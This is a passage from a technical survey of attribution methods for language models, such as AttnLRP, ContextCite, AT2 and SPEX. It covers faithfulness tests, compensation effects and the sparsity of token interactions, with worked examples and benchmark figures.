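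A high rank also doesn't show how much credit the subject got. On Llama-3.2-1B, where AttnLRP did best, only 39% of its positive relevance fell on the subject. The method may have spread credit too widely, or the model may actually have used other words. The benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities because it treats the grammatical subject as the correct answer. The subject can also be misidentified. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues used the first subject in the sentence, which isn't always the subject of the verb in question. Correcting the annotations raised the reported score for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81.

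### The case for propagation

The best argument for these methods is that they need only about one backward pass for all tokens together. Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, can run as a modified form of gradient times input. The modification replaces each product ab with ½ab plus a constant of equal value, which leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradients. This version of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

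AttnLRP ranked tokens better than CP-LRP and integrated gradients when Achtibat and colleagues tested next-word prediction on Wikipedia text with Llama 2-7b. They compared the model's output when the least relevant tokens were removed first with its output when the most relevant were. The difference, which is larger for better rankings, was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP and 4.05 for integrated gradients. About half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP came from its rules for attention, and the rest came from splitting credit equally between the two factors multiplied in the feed-forward layers. BERT's feed-forward layers don't multiply two factors this way, which could help explain why AttnLRP had no such lead when You and colleagues tested it on IMDB with BERT.

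Propagation also gives scores to neurons inside the network. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the small model Phi-1.5 predicts "Arctic", and AttnLRP ranked a neuron that responds to texts about cold among the most relevant. When Achtibat and colleagues switched that neuron off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons affect the output, but because they changed both at once, it doesn't isolate the role of the cold neuron.

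*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP-style rules outside language, to a trained forecasting model. It averages the absolute scores over many inputs to estimate how strongly a prediction depends on each input variable. Such an average may need less precision than an explanation of one sentence.

*Revisiting LRP* argues that existing versions of LRP for transformers do not account for how the model encodes position, and that this also breaks conservation. A head that always attends to the previous token, like the one in layer 1 of the A, B, A example, selects that token by its position, so crediting a word for the selection would be misleading.

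You et al. suggest applying one rule to a larger block of the attention computation, so that relevance no longer depends on the intermediate steps, but they did not test this. For 2 × 3 × 4, such a rule could assign 8 to each factor, whether the product is grouped as (2 × 3) × 4 or 2 × (3 × 4). It would still divide 24 among the factors, whereas leave-one-out assigns 24 to each.

### Backward rules as games

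*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a common framework for some of these rules. Two players move a piece backward through a ReLU network, from the output towards the input. At each neuron, the player whose turn it is decides whether to stop or continue, and the turn passes to the opponent when a weight is negative. When both play optimally, the gradient for an input equals the weighted number of visits to it on one player's turn minus the weighted number on the other's. In a second game, the players choose routes partly at random and are more likely to take those with larger contributions. At one setting of this randomness, the visits reproduce the αβ-rules exactly. According to the paper, a network's architecture doesn't determine which game to play.

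A different game gives different rules for splitting credit. For instance, less randomness concentrates credit on the strongest routes. In an image transformer, a version tuned to locate objects put 0.711 of its credit inside the object's outline, compared with 0.644 for AttnLRP. But AttnLRP was better at finding the pixels whose removal lowers the output most (6.43 against 7.48, where lower is better). The theory doesn't cover AttnLRP's softmax rule because the games hold the attention weights fixed. The experiments also used only images.

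## How is faithfulness tested, and when do additive scores pass?

Faithfulness tests that change the input differ in how much of it they remove and in whether they use the size of the scores or only their order, so the same method can do well on one test and badly on another.

### What the tests measure

The deletion and insertion tests from earlier sections remove or restore tokens from the highest score to the lowest, so they use only the order of the scores. Researchers often plot the output after each step and report the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

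Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each look at a single cut. If T is the set of the k highest-scoring tokens,

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N without T)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(T)

A good T has high comprehensiveness, because removing T lowers the output, and a sufficiency close to zero, because keeping only T barely lowers it. *ContextCite* measures comprehensiveness with log-probabilities and calls it the top-k drop. For k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out on this test, since leave-one-out measures exactly that drop for every token.

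Correlation with leave-one-out scores, as in the earlier comparison of CP-LRP and AttnLRP, is a sensible test if users care about removing one token at a time. However, it counts a token as unimportant whenever another token can make up for its removal.

Random masks cover many more cases. One keeps each token with a probability of one half, records v(S) for the set S that remains, and compares it with the prediction g(S) from the sum of the kept scores. The share of variance explained is

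R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − g(S))² / Σ (v(S) − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average output. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that always guessing the average would do as well. Methods that also score interactions, such as SPEX, often report this measure. *ContextCite* uses a more lenient one, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

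Tests with known relevant tokens, like the one that looks for the subject of a verb, don't require removing words, but they assume that the model relies on the words a person would point to. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) builds on this assumption by training a small network to predict from BERT's attention weights which words human annotators would mark. Mihaila prefers this standard because removing words creates unnatural inputs and because models can compensate for the missing ones. Both problems are real, but agreement with annotators measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the two kinds of test for three models on about 400 examples each. The absolute correlation between overlap with human annotations and performance on a removal test was below 0.04 for every model.

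### Two sentences with the same fact

Suppose a model uses three sentences of context to answer a question about the date of a meeting. Two of them give the date, and the third describes the weather. The output is 1 if at least one of the date sentences is present and 0 otherwise.

Removing any single sentence leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives all three sentences a score of zero and doesn't distinguish the two that contain the answer from the irrelevant one. The best additive fit to all eight subsets has a constant of 0.25 and gives each date sentence 0.5 and the weather sentence 0.

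| Date sentences present | Actual output | Predicted by leave-one-out | Predicted by the fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The fitted sum has an R² of 0.67 and a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual outputs. Leave-one-out exactly predicts the effect of removing any one token, but its R² is −0.33, which is worse than always guessing the average.

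The fitted scores rank the two date sentences first, so the deletion curve falls to 0 after two removals. Leave-one-out gives all three sentences the same score, so their order is arbitrary. If the weather sentence is removed first or second, the output stays at 1 until all three are gone.

Comprehensiveness with k = 1 is zero whichever sentence one removes. Sufficiency does better because either date sentence alone preserves the whole output. If the model needed both sentences, for example because one gave the day and the other the month, comprehensiveness would do better, because removing either sentence would destroy the answer and neither would be enough alone.

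### Changing how tokens disappear

Basu and Chakraborty use a small example to show how much the method of removing words can matter. A model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50. Deleting everything but "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, so the two words retain 79% of the signal and beat 92% of random selections of the same size. Filling the gaps with words from other texts instead, which produces "gorgeous a seductive an", gives a score of 0.61, so the same two words retain 39% of the signal and beat 68% of random selections.

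The researchers ran this comparison on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, keeping the 20% of tokens with the highest scores. They counted an explanation as at least weakly faithful if it beat 55% of random selections. For explanations based on attention, changing the removal method moved 5 of 28 results across that threshold. The largest gap was for a Llama 3.2 model deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. For long film reviews, the same model's win rate was higher with replacement (91.8% against 71.3%). Qwen 2.5's win rate on the sentence task was about 77% with either method, and that agreement is better evidence of faithfulness than a high score from one method alone.

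The test keeps only a fifth of the tokens, so most of the text the model sees is damaged. Tests that remove a sentence or two may depend less on the method.

Comparing the highest-scoring tokens with random ones reveals failures, even large ones, that raw scores would hide. In 18 of 56 settings with deletion, the highest-scoring tokens did worse than random ones, and 14 of these explanations came from gradients. Some of the shortfalls were tiny (49.4%, for instance), so not all 18 are convincing failures. Basu and Chakraborty applied the same idea to written reasoning steps. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on a sentiment task, which looks excellent, but the chosen steps beat only 20% of random selections because removing almost any steps did similar damage.

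Madsen and colleagues propose counting only interventions that are familiar from training, which would exclude zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks for ordinary models. Their own model, Steerling-8B, was trained on masked texts that each had their own masking rate, from none of the tokens to all of them, so any proportion of masked tokens is familiar from training. It was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

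This is a good answer to the question of which removal to use, but only for models trained this way. It doesn't solve redundancy, because the token scores are leave-one-out scores with a mask the model was trained on. Two words that can stand in for each other would both still get zero.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, suggest an alternative for ordinary models. They average the probability of the response over every replacement for a token, weighting each by how likely the model considers it in that place. This keeps the input close to natural text, but it also changes what the score means. If the rest of the prompt makes a word almost certain, the likely replacement is the word itself, so the score is near zero however much the model relies on that word. The evidence is still thin, covering eight models and seven prompts.

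### When later layers compensate

Removing one part of a network can also change what the other parts contribute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the original answer. In one example, replacing layer 18's output made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

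Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that is not lost when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the original contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Possibly 30% of it came from layer normalisation, which scales up the rest of the residual stream when removing a head's contribution reduces the stream's norm.

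These experiments remove parts of the network while the prompt stays the same. Removing a token instead gives a leave-one-out score that already includes any compensation, so it correctly measures the effect of removal. The score can mislead when researchers use it to judge a method that measures contributions in the original run, because the two could give 0.5 and 0.2 for the same token without either being wrong.

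Compensation makes token effects non-additive when a backup switches on only if a signal disappears, which creates an interaction just like the second date sentence. There is no interaction if a component always cancels a fixed share of the signal. If it cancels 60%, the signal's effect is 40% of what it would otherwise be, and a sum can represent that.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence for fixed cancellation. They had four language models judge statements as true or false and located one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting these neurons' signal, they turned it down in steps from its normal value (λ = 1) to a neutral one (λ = 0) and on to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). A backup should do nothing until the signal gets weak enough. The contributions of later components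 mostly followed straight lines:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that these components were already opposing the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91.

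*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) supports the idea that the response is specific. Removing the three heads that mainly perform a task allowed their backups to be identified with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave a score of only 0.40. That result fits either account, because a component that cancels one particular signal would also respond only when that signal changes.

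The straight lines are encouraging for additive scores, but they flatten out once the signal goes past λ = −1, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output relates to words for truth and falsity. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda reported for other tasks and components.

### Fitting a sum to whole sentences

The strongest results for additive scores come from crediting sentences in a long context. To explain a response, *ContextCite* removes about half of the sentences at random, computes the probability of the same response, and repeats this with other random selections. It then fits a sum with one weight per sentence and uses these weights as the scores.

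The fit is easier because the sum predicts the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), rather than p itself. Suppose the odds of a response are 100 to 1, removing either of two sentences divides them by 10, and removing both makes them even. On the log scale, each sentence contributes 2.3 and the effects add exactly. Measuring the same effects in probabilities creates an interaction, because removing one sentence lowers p by 0.081, from 0.990 to 0.909, while removing both lowers it by 0.490, to 0.5.

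The other choice is to use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises non-zero weights and so sets most of them to zero. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, LASSO used 32 runs to fit weights for 98 sentences, while ordinary regression would need at least 98 runs for a unique answer. Two sentences were mainly responsible for Llama-3-8B's response, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

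This works because few sentences usually matter. For news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles, only a few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed. That count is based on leave-one-out, though, so it misses sentences whose facts appear elsewhere in the text. News articles often repeat facts, so some sentences may look irrelevant only because another sentence gives the same information.

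### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, remove the need to run these experiments for every new response. Their method, AT2, gives each attention head one learned weight θₕ. The score of a source is

score = Σ θₕ · (attention from the response to the source in head h)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. Averaging attention over heads is the special case in which all the weights are equal. This is a poor choice when heads do different things. As Phi-3.5-mini lists the lengths of three field goals in a football report, one head attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25", while others attend to seemingly unrelated words.

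To learn the weights, the researchers took 2,000 examples, removed random tokens from each 32 times, and adjusted θ so that the summed scores correlated with the log odds of the response. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

The tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and summaries. The measures were the LDS and the drop in log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. AT2 did about as well as additive models fitted separately to each response with many removals, and better than gradients or average attention. This held for both sentences and individual tokens. Weights learned from general instructions worked about as well as weights learned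 on the task itself. Using AT2 to cut irrelevant passages from the context of multi-step questions improved the answers more than using additive models fitted to 32 removals.

These are good results for a method that needs so little compute. They show that AT2 comes close to the best available sum, but not that a sum describes the model well. The formula also uses only attention from the response itself, so a word that affects the answer by changing where other words attend could get a low score, although training on real removals might make up for this.

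### How redundancy limits a sum

The date example shows what would make additive scores fail on sentences. Let the output be 1 if at least one of k sentences is present and 0 otherwise. Over all random masks, the best sum then explains a share of the variance equal to

R² = k / (2ᵏ − 1)

That is 67% for two sentences, 43% for three and 16% for five. The percentages are the same if the output requires all k sentences, as it might for a question that takes several steps to answer. With five copies of a fact, a random half of the context leaves out all five only once in 32 tries, so a method that makes 32 runs may barely detect the fact's effect.

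Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens avoids many interactions between units, because words that depend on each other are often in the same sentence. If "not" and "bad" belong to the same unit, credit doesn't have to be divided between them. Removing a sentence also leaves more natural text than removing individual words. Larger units don't help when two sentences repeat the same fact or when an answer requires combining two passages, and they can't identify which word in a sentence mattered.

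SHAP's results against SLALOM showed that additive scores can rank inputs well even when their sum predicts poorly. In the date example, predictions from the fitted scores are off by 0.25 for every subset, but the scores rank both relevant sentences above the irrelevant one.

Neither the LDS nor the top-k drop measures whether the predicted changes have the right size. Someone who wants to find the passage behind a claim can reasonably rely on methods that score well on these metrics. To learn whether the model would still make the claim without that passage, it is safer to remove the passage and check.

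### Long answers and chains of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Evidence in the prompt can then affect the answer through that written reasoning, so a score that measures only the evidence's direct effect may be very low.

AT2 can treat a model's written reasoning as another source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, using questions about passages and about opinions on global issues, and again found AT2 comparable to sums fitted to each response. This identifies the reasoning steps behind an answer but doesn't trace those steps back to their evidence.

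FlashTrace, a 2026 method by Pan and colleagues, goes further back. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, it follows credit from the answer through the generated tokens for a limited number of steps. VTRACE instead adds up paths of every length. If Ŵ is a matrix of direct contributions from earlier to later tokens and γ controls the weight of longer paths, the total is

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

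The sum over all paths has a finite number of terms because a token can affect only later tokens. In one image, the relevant evidence was an officer's cap, which ranked 164th of 176 image regions by its direct contribution, 51st by its strongest path alone, and 2nd by the sum over all paths.

To compare image regions with words, VTRACE then masks the whole image, all the text, and both, and uses the Shapley value to divide the joint effect between image and text. If masking the image alone lowers the log-probability by 2, the text alone by 5 and both by 10, the image gets 3.5 and the text 6.5. The interaction of 3 is split equally between the two scores, which don't show it separately. Removing this step lowered the average insertion score for image and text together by only 0.008, so it matters less than the paths do.

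FlashTrace was VTRACE's closest competitor on most benchmarks that ranked image and text together. On the mathematical benchmark MathVista, for example, VTRACE's insertion score was 0.647 and FlashTrace's was 0.574. The test measures the probability of each word in the original response, given the original words before it. If the model has already written "badge", it can use that word even after the badge has been removed from the image. The scores are fair for comparing methods on a fixed response, but they don't show what the model would have written without the evidence.

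*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for long inputs that needs one forward and one backward pass. The method starts with the vector for the predicted token and sends it back through the network, dividing each head's share among queries, keys and values in fixed proportions. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first number in each pair measures the probability of the correct next token after removing the highest-scoring tokens (lower is better), and the second measures it after keeping only those tokens (higher is better).

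| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 5.79 / 33.88 | 17.73 / 92.51 | 69.34 / 99.51 |
| Average attention | 6.57 / 25.78 | 17.06 / 89.46 | 79.89 / 91.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.92 / 24.49 | 17.92 / 79.53 | 81.29 / 92.41 |
| Random scores | 14.22 / 22.78 | 50.64 / 52.39 | 84.44 / 85.93 |

The new method clearly outperforms the others on film reviews and on keeping the right tokens for facts. For questions about a passage, average attention does almost as well, probably because the model can often copy the answer from the place it attends to. The researchers removed tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, an intervention that Madsen and colleagues reject. They also left AttnLRP out of the comparison, even though it handles the softmax the same way as the new method.

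## Does reporting interactions between tokens describe the model better?

Scores for groups of tokens usually predict a model's output better than scores for individual tokens do when random parts of the text are missing. The improvement can be large or barely noticeable, and achieving it takes thousands of model runs per text.

For "not bad", adding a score for the pair makes the sum match the model's output for every subset of the words. But a text of n tokens can need 2ⁿ scores, so practical methods leave out most groups of tokens. They differ in which groups they keep and how they handle the interactions they leave out.

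### From Shapley values to interaction indices

An interaction index scores every group of up to ℓ tokens. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3.9 million groups of four, so ℓ has to be small. Each index therefore needs a rule for dividing any interaction that involves more than ℓ tokens among the smaller groups.

The oldest indices measure how strongly a pair interacts when some set T of other tokens is present:

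v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

The Shapley interaction index averages this over all sets T with weights like those of the Shapley value, while the Banzhaf interaction index weights every T equally. Both indices extend to larger groups in the same way. Neither satisfies completeness, so the scores need not sum to the change in the output (*Faith-Shap*, 2022). According to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), the Shapley version can therefore exaggerate interactions or seem to give them the wrong sign.

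The Shapley-Taylor index restores completeness. It assigns each group of fewer than ℓ tokens exactly that group's own interaction, and splits each interaction between more than ℓ tokens equally among its subgroups of ℓ tokens.

Faith-Shap instead fits a surrogate with one term for each group of up to ℓ tokens. It minimises the squared error over all subsets, giving the most weight to those that contain almost all or almost none of the tokens. Faith-Banzhaf weights all subsets equally, so it has the lowest mean squared error of any surrogate of its size on uniformly random masks, but it doesn't guarantee completeness.

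The A, B, A model from earlier shows how much the choice matters. Its logit consists of 3.33 for B and 6.31 for all three tokens together, and every two-way interaction is zero. With ℓ = 2, the indices give these scores:

| Index | Each A | B | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2.10 | 5.44 | 3.16 | 19.12 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.58 | 4.91 | 3.16 | 17.54 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 3.33 | 2.10 | 9.65 |
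| Faith-Shap | −1.05 | 2.28 | 3.16 | 9.65 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (constant 0.79) | −1.58 | 1.76 | 3.16 | 8.86 |

All five methods give every pair a positive score, although no pair interacts without the third token. The first two methods' scores sum to about twice the logit of 9.65. Shapley-Taylor has the right total but predicts 5.44 for B and one A, where the model outputs 3.33. Faith-Shap is exact for the full and empty inputs and off by 1.05 for all others. It does this by giving each A a negative score, even though adding an A never lowers the logit. Faith-Banzhaf is off by 0.79 on every input.

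Exact computation also requires many model evaluations. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that the formula for Faith-Shap requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets, even when computing only pairwise interactions.

Gradient methods can also score interactions between tokens. Integrated Hessians accumulates second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for one token changes as another token changes. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a continuous counterpart of the Shapley-Taylor index. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) builds interaction scores by applying integrated gradients repeatedly. For "not bad", the first application gives "not" a score of 2, and the second divides that score into 0.5 from "not" itself and 1.5 from "bad".

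Hao and colleagues (2021) applied integrated gradients to attention weights, which scores each pair of tokens in each head. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) also started from pairs, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. They then used the Shapley value to convert the results into one score per token, so the final scores no longer show the pairs.

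### How SPEX finds groups without listing them

SPEX (Kang, Butler and colleagues, February 2025) avoids going through all possible groups. It can handle about 1,000 words or sentences and needs only the model's outputs for masked versions of the text.

The method writes the output as a Fourier expansion, with one coefficient F(k) for each group k:

v(S) = Σ ± F(k), summing over all groups k

The sign is plus if S contains an even number of the group's tokens and minus if it contains an odd number. For "not bad", the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty group, −1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 1.5 for the pair. With both words present, the sum is −0.5 + 1 − 0 + 1.5 = 2, which matches the model's output. The Möbius transform from earlier describes the same outputs, but it adds and subtracts many of them, so small random errors can build up. Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all masks,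 which keeps such errors small.

SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning that only a few coefficients are large and these belong to small groups. It uses a random matrix to generate 2ᵇ masks, or 256 for b = 8. A Fourier transform of the outputs for these masks gives 256 numbers. Each is the sum of many coefficients, but since most coefficients are close to zero, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient. Two large coefficients can still fall in the same sum, so SPEX uses three independent sets of masks. Coefficients that share a sum in one set will probably be in different sums in another.

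To find out which group a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 masks with some tokens flipped from present to absent or from absent to present. The coefficient changes sign if the group contains an odd number of the flipped tokens, so each repetition shows whether that number is odd or even.

Flipping one token at a time would identify any group, but would take 1,000 repetitions for 1,000 tokens. SPEX instead chooses the flips according to a BCH code, which is designed to correct errors in transmitted messages. About t · log n repetitions are enough to identify any group of up to t of the n tokens. The code also tolerates some wrong answers, which occur when the smaller coefficients in a sum obscure the sign. Decoding is guaranteed to succeed if the group's size plus the number of wrong answers is at most t. With t = 5, SPEX can identify a group of three tokens despite two wrong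 answers.

After decoding a group, SPEX estimates its coefficient and subtracts it from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another coefficient alone in one of those sums, so SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more groups. The resulting coefficients make up the surrogate, which predicts the output for any mask.

The surrogate also gives the Shapley values and the other indices. For token i, the Shapley value is

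φᵢ = −2 Σ F(k)/|k|, summing over the groups k that contain i and have an odd number of tokens

For "not" this gives −2 · (−1) = 2. The pair's coefficient of 1.5 does not affect the result because the pair has an even number of tokens.

The number of runs is approximately C · 2ᵇ · t · log n, where C is the number of mask sets. With C = 3, b = 8, t = 5 and n = 1,000, a base-2 logarithm gives about 38,000 runs. Kang and colleagues list 43,008 for this length, which is higher because suitable codes exist only in certain sizes. That is a lot of runs, but far fewer than the more than 8 trillion groups of five among 1,000 tokens.

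### How much better are the predictions?

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. They masked whole sentences in HotpotQA and individual words in the other two datasets. For each text, they compared predicted and actual outputs over 10,000 random masks. The table shows the average R² for some of the lengths they tested.

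| Text | Units | Best single-unit scores | Best interaction index | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 (up to 4 words) | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 (pairs) | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 (pairs) | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.84 (up to 4 sentences) | 0.87 |
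| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 (pairs) | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

Kang and colleagues report an advantage of up to 20% over single-token methods for large inputs. The advantage is clearest for reviews and almost disappears for DROP passages of 256 to 511 words. For those passages, the surrogate explains less than half the variance even with interactions. The perfect result for the shortest reviews is unsurprising, because for texts of up to 14 words SPEX runs the model more times than there are possible masks.

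The single-unit results for HotpotQA, which look poor next to those of *ContextCite*, use a different measure. *ContextCite* checked how well a sum ranks log odds, while Kang and colleagues measured how far a sum's predictions were from the average log-probability of the response's tokens. That average can't rise above zero, and this limit may produce some of the interactions they found.

Random masks also favour methods designed for them. SHAP scored −17.31 on the longest reviews, partly because it gives the most weight to texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty, while random masks remove about half the words. That result is weak evidence about whether SHAP's scores are useful when only a word or two is removed.

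### "Never fails" and the harmless trolley

Kang and colleagues report that single-token methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores in the earlier review "Her acting never fails to impress". These scores correctly reflect the words' role in this sentence, but someone who saw only the scores would expect "fails" to sound positive even without "never". SPEX instead gives the positive score to the pair.

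Kang and colleagues used a modified trolley problem to look for the cause of a model's mistake. In their version, the runaway trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track, so pulling the lever would achieve nothing and might strain a muscle. Asked whether it is true or false that one should not pull the lever, GPT-4o mini incorrectly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever".

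Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been responding to the original puzzle. The four words fit that explanation but could also fit others. Replacing "trolley" with "bus" throughout would be a useful test.

A follow-up test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, about not having stretched, and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Removing that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, which supports SPEX's result, even though the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever and so should have helped.

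### Using smaller groups to find larger ones

SPEX performs poorly with few runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave each method 8n · log₂ n runs per text. On three of four datasets, the words or sentences SPEX found were less influential than those found by a simple sum fitted with LASSO. Their own method, ProxySPEX, reduces the number of runs by assuming that important groups of words or sentences contain smaller important groups.

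They checked this assumption on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, using SPEX surrogates with an R² above 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one token from its group and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, this was true for more than 80% of the smaller groups.

Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier expansion itself. If an output requires three tokens at once, it has a single Möbius interaction but eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three. The hierarchy therefore doesn't show that two of the tokens would interact without the third, but it makes the group easier to find, because removing any one token changes the average output.

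ProxySPEX takes advantage of this with gradient-boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. A tree first splits the masks by the presence of one influential token, then splits each part by another. Tokens on the same path can therefore form an interaction. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks.
2. Train the trees to predict its outputs.
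3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest, of which about 200 are enough.
4. Fit these coefficients to the original outputs again, if that improves the predictions.

ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to build equally accurate surrogates. Including the time to train the trees, it was about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, a larger model that compares images with text. Its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those of the LASSO sum. But a text of 400 words still took about 6,900 runs at the smallest budget Butler and colleagues tested.

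The trees did badly on an artificial function made of ten random five-token groups with no smaller groups inside them. No single split improves the prediction of such a function, so the trees have no useful first split.

A newer method, ProxySHAP, calculates interaction indices from the trees much faster. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) reports lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and applies ProxySHAP to more than 1,000 features. ProxySHAP can also correct for differences between the trees and the model, but for groups of up to k tokens in a text of n tokens, this needs far more than nᵏ⁻¹ runs, which is far more than a million for triples in a text of 1,000 tokens. Most of these tests measured how accurately a method estimates an index, but an accurate estimate of a pairwise index can still describe a model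 poorly if the model has strong three-way interactions.

### Are interactions really sparse?

The best direct counts of interactions use a small number of words from each sentence. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) selected ten words from each of 1,000 sentences and calculated all 1,024 possible interactions in three language models. They counted an interaction if it was at least 5% as strong as the strongest one. On average, they counted 29 interactions per sentence for OPT-1.3B, 51 for LLaMA-7B and 30 for Aquila-7B. Interactions among many words were usually close to zero.

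They also prove an upper limit on the number of interactions under three conditions:

- Interactions above some size are zero.
- The average output rises as more words are present.
- The average output doesn't fall too steeply as words disappear.

The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. The remaining sentences had more interactions on average, up to 80 for LLaMA-7B. The first condition assumes part of what one might want to prove, though in the experiments it excluded only the interaction among all ten words. The resulting limits averaged between 184 and 293, well above the actual counts.

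*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of interactions at 50 to 150 per input. The study tracked interactions in Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters during fine-tuning. The interactions that lasted through training mostly involved few words, and in most cases more than half of them also appeared in a different model. Those that disappeared, or appeared late in training, mostly involved many words, and their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out.

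These larger interactions, which the researchers call noise, could still matter for predicting the effect of removing words, because effects that cancel when all the words are present may not cancel when some are missing.

This is decent evidence that a few dozen interactions dominate when a small model reads ten or so selected words. The evidence for long texts is weaker. For the longest reviews, SPEX found about 82 coefficients per text, which explained 71% of the variance. The remaining variance could come from many small interactions or from large ones that SPEX missed. None of these studies counts interactions in a language model known to have more than 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how sparse interactions are in the largest current models.

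Redundancy is a likely reason for sparsity to fail. If five sentences state the same fact and any one of them is enough, the Möbius transform needs 31 interactions to describe their effect. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by also allowing "or" interactions, which are active whenever at least one member of the group is present, so a single interaction covers all five sentences. Neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX includes such terms in its surrogate, though Butler and colleagues give a formula for calculating them afterwards.

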